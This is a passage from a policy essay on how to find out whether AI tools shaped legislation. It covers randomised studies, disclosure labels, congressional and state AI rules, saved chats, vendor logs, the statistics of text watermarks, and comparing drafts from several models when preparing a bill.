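Following the bills until they became law would take much longer. Around 17% of bills pass in state legislatures, so a study would need about 3,000 bills per group to get 515 laws in each, and more to account for drafts by the same lawyer.

The experiment would measure how AI affects drafts by trained lawyers, but the more worrying drafts come from staff and outside groups. Legislatures can't easily stop staff from using chatbots, but they could randomise which offices are encouraged to use them. The POPVOX Foundation trains congressional offices one at a time, and Wilson told Tews that some staff had never used the tools. Suppose a random half of offices received the training first, and it raised their AI use from 15% to 35% of bills. If AI's default made a provision 20 points more common in AI-assisted drafts, the provision would become 4 points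 more common across those offices' drafts. Detecting that difference would take about 2,100 bills in each group.

### When everyone uses the same tool

Nearly all of these comparisons need some offices that don't use the tool. If 15% of offices use a chatbot that favours clauses creating a private right to sue, those clauses will be more common in their laws than in other offices' laws. If every office uses it, the clauses become more common everywhere, and comparing offices would not detect the change. An investigator could only compare new laws with older ones, and would have to separate the tool's effect from years of changing politics.

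Other kinds of writing may already be close to that point. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of papers in a large biomedical archive were AI-assisted by the end of 2025. If legislation reached the same level, the remaining 11% would come from offices that had resisted AI for years, which might differ from the others in many ways. Detector errors would also distort the comparison more. Even if a detector caught 80% of AI-drafted laws, the ones it missed would make up 62% of the supposedly human group, and the 8-point gap from the earlier example would shrink to 3.

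If a model's bias affects only some subjects or one vendor's customers, investigators can compare the affected laws with others. For example, if a model favoured AI companies only in bills on AI liability, investigators could compare those bills with bills on liability for other products. The effect could be large enough for an investigator who suspected the right subject to find it in a modest number of laws.

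Model updates can reveal an effect even when everyone uses the same tool. If the dominant chatbot's default time limit changed from 60 days to 30 and new laws made the same change, the tool would be the obvious explanation. A default that all vendors share and never change would produce no such shift. To measure its effect, an investigator would have to persuade some offices to draft without AI.

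## Records that would show AI involvement directly

A provenance record, made during drafting, shows where a passage came from. If the sponsor of the data broker bill had saved one chat, anyone allowed to read it could see whether the tool had proposed the 60-day period, without using a detector or comparing the bill with thousands of other laws. Porto Alegre's council published such a record voluntarily. Few legislatures seem to ask for one, and in Congress hardly anyone checks whether staff follow the existing AI rules.

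### Disclosure labels

The simplest record is a public label on the bill in which the sponsor's office states that AI helped to write it. A label is good evidence that somebody used AI, since few people would falsely admit to it, but a missing label doesn't show that the bill was written without AI.

Labels can also be vague. The Committee on House Administration (2024) labelled a report on its AI guardrails with a footnote explaining that people wrote the early drafts, an AI tool helped with clarity and brevity midway, and people did the later reviews. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) gave more detail in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, disclosing that a model helped them to gather and combine sources for the paper, criticised parts of the text, wrote the first draft of a table and helped with the final edit. Neither label named the model,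 so an investigator wouldn't know which model's defaults to test.

Fourie and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure as AI's role moves from wording to substance. For a bill, a spelling check might need one line, while a 60-day period that the tool suggested would need its own entry. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the office noticing that the tool made a choice. If a chatbot reversed a comparison while correcting the grammar and the staffer missed the change, the staffer could honestly report that the chatbot had changed only the wording.

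### What the rules require

*Ethical principles*, part of the Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines on AI, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version, and to store data continuously for audits. Under the UK government's generative AI framework, staff should "clearly signpost when generative AI has been used to create content". Suvanto and colleagues point out that such advice is usually not mandatory, and that disclosure is largely missing from official parliamentary texts.

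| Rules | Disclosure and records | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPU guidelines | Label with tool and version, and store data for audits | No | Each parliament, if it chooses to |
| UK government framework | Signpost AI content, and label it where possible | No | No known system of checks |
| US House policy | No apparent duty to label bills or save prompts | Yes, for its limits on use | Mainly staff, by reporting violations |
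| US Senate policies | No apparent duty to label bills or save prompts | Yes, for their limits on use | No known enforcement |
| US state legislatures | Varies, and most had no official staff policy in 2025 | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |

The House AI policy dates from September 2024. The Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) described it as a foundation for later rules. Staff who break the rules can in theory lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs or go to prison, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that catching violations depends largely on staff reporting a colleague or themselves. Some offices do more, such as Senator Elissa Slotkin's, which bars staff from using AI to generate final products like floor speeches and carries out unannounced spot checks.

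For bills, the House's 2024 guardrails called only for "considerations for disclosing when AI has contributed to legislative drafting". The House had briefly required staff to report back if they used ChatGPT Plus subscriptions paid for by its Chief Administrative Officer. The officer stopped paying in February 2024, which also ended the reporting requirement, and hoped more staff would use the tool as a result. This suggests House officials saw even modest paperwork as a deterrent.

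The House keeps a list of the ways its staff use AI. The version in the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) includes bill drafting, specifically correcting grammar, refining drafts and summarising. The list shows that staff use AI on bills, but it does not identify any of those bills.

A labelling rule would also have to define "using AI". The Committee on House Administration (2024) reviewed the House's software and found that vendors had already built AI into products staff used every day, so staff could use AI without opening a chatbot. The committee responded by paying more attention to software purchases, but purchase records would show only which tools an office has, not what it did with them.

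The March 2026 Senate memo approving three chatbots recommends one of them, Copilot, for "drafting and editing documents" and other routine work, according to the excerpt in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*.

In state legislatures, AI use has grown much faster than formal policies on it. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* cites surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which the share of legislative staff using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, while the share of offices with a formal policy rose only from 20% to 23.5%. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers increasingly turn to AI for legislative work* (2025) also reports that most states had no official policy for legislative staff. Will Clark of the National Conference thinks actual use is higher, because the survey counts only people willing to admit it. People who won't admit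 to using AI in a survey seem even less likely to disclose it on a bill.

A formal policy doesn't necessarily require records. For example, Idaho's legislative staff office issued guidance in April 2026 that tells staff to check every figure and statement and to finish the work by hand. That should catch errors, but a fact-check wouldn't flag a drafting choice such as a 60-day period, because it is neither true nor false.

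### Saved prompts and tracked changes

A saved chat can show what the sponsor requested and what the tool added. The sponsor's office holds the chat unless a staffer used a personal account. A useful record includes the whole conversation, the product and version, the date and any documents the staffer uploaded. If a staffer asked for a 60-day period in the third message but saved only the first, the period could look like the tool's addition. Even a complete chat may not show the vendor's standing instructions to the tool.

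Whether the public can access these chats is unsettled. Washington's legislature is redrafting its AI policy, and McNally reports that one of the main questions is whether staff prompts count as public records under state law. California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance and ethics rules, has drafted a policy for its staff that could serve as a model. The draft states that the public records law may cover what staff enter, instructs them to keep records of how they reached a result, and requires them to tell a supervisor when they use AI.

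Tracked changes show how a bill was edited after the first draft. Legislative counsel and committee staff hold most of these versions, and with all of them a researcher could directly measure how often a default survives. But if a staffer pastes in a finished bill, the software records one large insertion under the staffer's name, so the researcher would also need the saved chat to see where the text came from. The House's Comparative Print Suite uses AI to compare proposed legislation with current law. It can help staff see that a bill would create a 60-day period, but it doesn't show who came up with the idea.

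### Vendor logs

The company behind a chatbot may have its own copy of the conversation, along with the time, the account, the model version and the standing instructions. This record could be the best available evidence if an office has deleted its copy. The record would not prove that the office used the answer, so an investigator would still have to match the logged text to a draft of the bill.

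A vendor could also search its logs for a bill's text without knowing who wrote the bill. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this approach on a database of 15 million machine-written texts. Searching by meaning found 80% to 97% of passages that another model had paraphrased and wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written ones. A search for bills would have to exclude logs from after a bill became public, because people paste public bills into chatbots. It could still produce a false match if a staffer had written a bill alone and asked the chatbot to proofread it.

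Vendors delete logs, and some business customers pay for products that keep very little. Courts can sometimes order vendors to preserve them. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chatbot output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover OpenAI's enterprise customers, which might well include a legislature. A legislature would do better to require log retention and access in its contract, especially since the vendor may not want to release evidence of its own influence.

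### Watermarks

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the words and pieces of words a model chooses. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a tester with the right key can measure it. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a widely studied version in 2023.

Before the model chooses each word, a secret key divides its vocabulary into two halves. The software slightly raises the probability of every word in one half, the favoured half, and the model then chooses as usual. A tester with the key reconstructs the halves and counts the favoured words. Text without the watermark should contain about 50%, so the tester calculates how far the count is above that:

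z = (count − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the number of words. In 400 words, the tester expects 200 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 248 gives z = 4.8, and unmarked text would score that high less than once in a million times.

Suppose a lawyer then rewrites half of the words. The 200 remaining words still contain about 124 favoured ones (62%), but the 200 new words contain about 100. The expected total falls to 224 and z to 2.4. About one in 120 unmarked sections scores that high, so a search of 10,000 human-written sections using that threshold would produce about 80 false alarms.

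This calculation works if the favoured half stays the same, or if the lawyer rewrites one continuous block. In Kirchenbauer's version, the favoured half changes with the preceding word, so replacing a word also disrupts the mark on the next one. If the lawyer changes words at random, only about a quarter of the words will be unchanged and follow an unchanged word.

| 400-word passage from a watermarked model | Expected favoured words | z |
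|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 248 | 4.8 |
| Half rewritten, in one block | 224 | 2.4 |
| Half rewritten, at random, with halves that depend on the preceding word | 212 | 1.2 |
| Unedited, but half is fixed legal wording | 224 | 2.4 |
| Half fixed wording, and half of the rest rewritten in one block | 212 | 1.2 |

Fixed legal wording weakens the mark because it leaves the model almost no choice of words. In the phrase "is amended by adding", for example, the model might give "by" a 99% chance after "amended". If "by" is not one of the favoured words, those words share the remaining 1%. An adjustment that turns an even choice into 62% multiplies the odds by about 1.6, so it raises that 1% only to 1.6%, and the model still almost always writes "by". A stronger adjustment would leave a clearer mark, but it might also produce "is amended through adding" or replace "shall" with "may".

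Watermarks are also hard to detect in short clauses. Even with no fixed wording and no editing, a 40-word clause would have an average z-score of only 1.5. If half the wording is fixed, the tester needs about 1,600 words instead of 400 to reach an average of 4.8. A tester is therefore more likely to detect a watermark in a bill's findings than in the clause that sets a penalty.

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, using a system called SynthID. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but had not released it, partly because users could remove it by having another model reword the text. Anthropic had not announced one for Claude by the end of 2025. The European Union's AI Act may change this, because it requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. The requirement, which exempts tools that only help with standard editing, was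 originally due to apply from August 2026.

Until all the main vendors use watermarks, the absence of one is almost no evidence about whether AI wrote a bill. People can also run many open models themselves and switch the watermark off. The vendor usually controls the key needed to detect its watermark, so an investigator who suspects that Google's model influenced a law might need Google's help to test the text.

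### Comparing drafts before choosing one

Even a perfect log shows only what one tool proposed. A legislature could also show the sponsor the alternatives while the sponsor can still choose between them. Legislative counsel would give the same instruction to several models and a human drafter, list the discretionary provisions on which the drafts differ, and ask the sponsor to decide each one in writing.

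Suppose the instruction is "A gym that lets people join online must let them cancel online." The drafts and decisions in this example are invented.

| Provision | Model A | Model B | Model C | Human drafter | Sponsor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Consumer agency | Attorney general | Attorney general, who already handles gym complaints |
| Members' right to sue | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, to avoid lawsuits over small sums |
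| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | None | None, since a gym can cancel a membership in a day |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 | $2,500 | $500 | Asked the sponsor | $1,000 per violation |
| Exemption for small gyms | None | Under 10 employees | None | None | None, because any gym that accepts online sign-ups can accept cancellations |
| Existing memberships | Silent | Silent | Silent | Asked the sponsor | Covered |

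The 30-day period shows why a human draft is useful. All three models added it, so comparing only their drafts would have made it look like a standard part of such a bill. The human drafter also asked about existing members, a question that was absent from the models' drafts. If all four drafts had omitted it, comparing them would not have revealed the gap, so counsel should also use a checklist of common provisions.

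Finding out whether 30 days is a stable default would take an audit with repeated drafts. Comparing one draft from each model only needs to show the sponsor that there is a choice. It would also give researchers a rough idea of what the bill might have looked like without AI.

The sponsor could still be influenced by the options on the list. To reduce this, counsel could ask open questions before showing the drafts. The signed decisions would then include any changes of mind. Fourie and colleagues similarly recommend making a specific person answerable for each decision a model contributes to. A signature doesn't prove that the person thought hard about the decision, but the reasons should make careless approval easier to spot.

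### Objections to keeping records

Members need to discuss unfinished ideas with legislative counsel in confidence. A member might ask for three versions of a tax bill and abandon two, and opponents could use the abandoned versions in an election. This is a good reason not to publish every chat immediately, but the office could keep the record sealed. On the day the member introduces the bill, the office could file a hash of the record, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone later altered the record, the code would no longer match. The hash would reveal nothing about the discussion, though it couldn't prevent an office from leaving out an embarrassing chat.

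Legislative privilege is a harder obstacle for outsiders. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from having to answer elsewhere for their legislative work, and the Supreme Court extended much of that protection to their aides in 1972. The Freedom of Information Act also does not cover Congress. Privilege mainly limits who can force members to release records. A chamber can still set rules for its own members, and members can publish their own records.

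Maggy Krell's proposed amendment in California would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making. According to NPR, it would still allow AI for research and analysis, and Ryan Calo warns that such a ban has to be precise about what it prohibits. Written decisions like those on the gym bill would help show that a person had made the choices. But sponsors who could lose a whole law would also have a strong reason to hide their use of AI, so a record-keeping rule would probably get more honest answers if it didn't carry that penalty.

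The staff time needed depends on the record. The House's legislative counsel prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24. If saving a chat and filling in a label took ten minutes per bill, the total would be about 5,100 hours, or one and a quarter full-time jobs over two years. If a separate human draft took four hours, writing one for every bill would occupy about 30 of the office's 78 attorneys, which is clearly too much. Writing them for a random 2% of bills would take less than one full-time job, and offices couldn't predict which bills would be chosen.

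Labels may also become meaningless as AI use spreads, because readers will learn to ignore "AI-assisted" if it appears on 95% of bills. Recording what the tool contributed would avoid this problem. An entry such as "Claude proposed the 30-day period and the sponsor removed it" would be informative even if every office used AI.

Some people think none of this is necessary because sponsors are responsible for their bills, whoever drafts them. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, takes this approach and makes individuals responsible for the content they produce, use and sign off on. This seems right as a rule about blame, because a sponsor shouldn't be able to excuse a bad clause by saying that a chatbot or an intern wrote it.

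But holding each sponsor responsible for their own bill doesn't reveal a pattern across hundreds of bills. If 200 sponsors each accept the same 30-day period from the same model, each can defend the choice, and nobody will know they had a common source unless someone recorded it. Lobbyists' drafts create the same problem, so the disclosure rule should cover any outside source of text. Otherwise a sponsor would have to disclose a clause from Claude but not the same clause from a lobbyist who had used Claude to write it.
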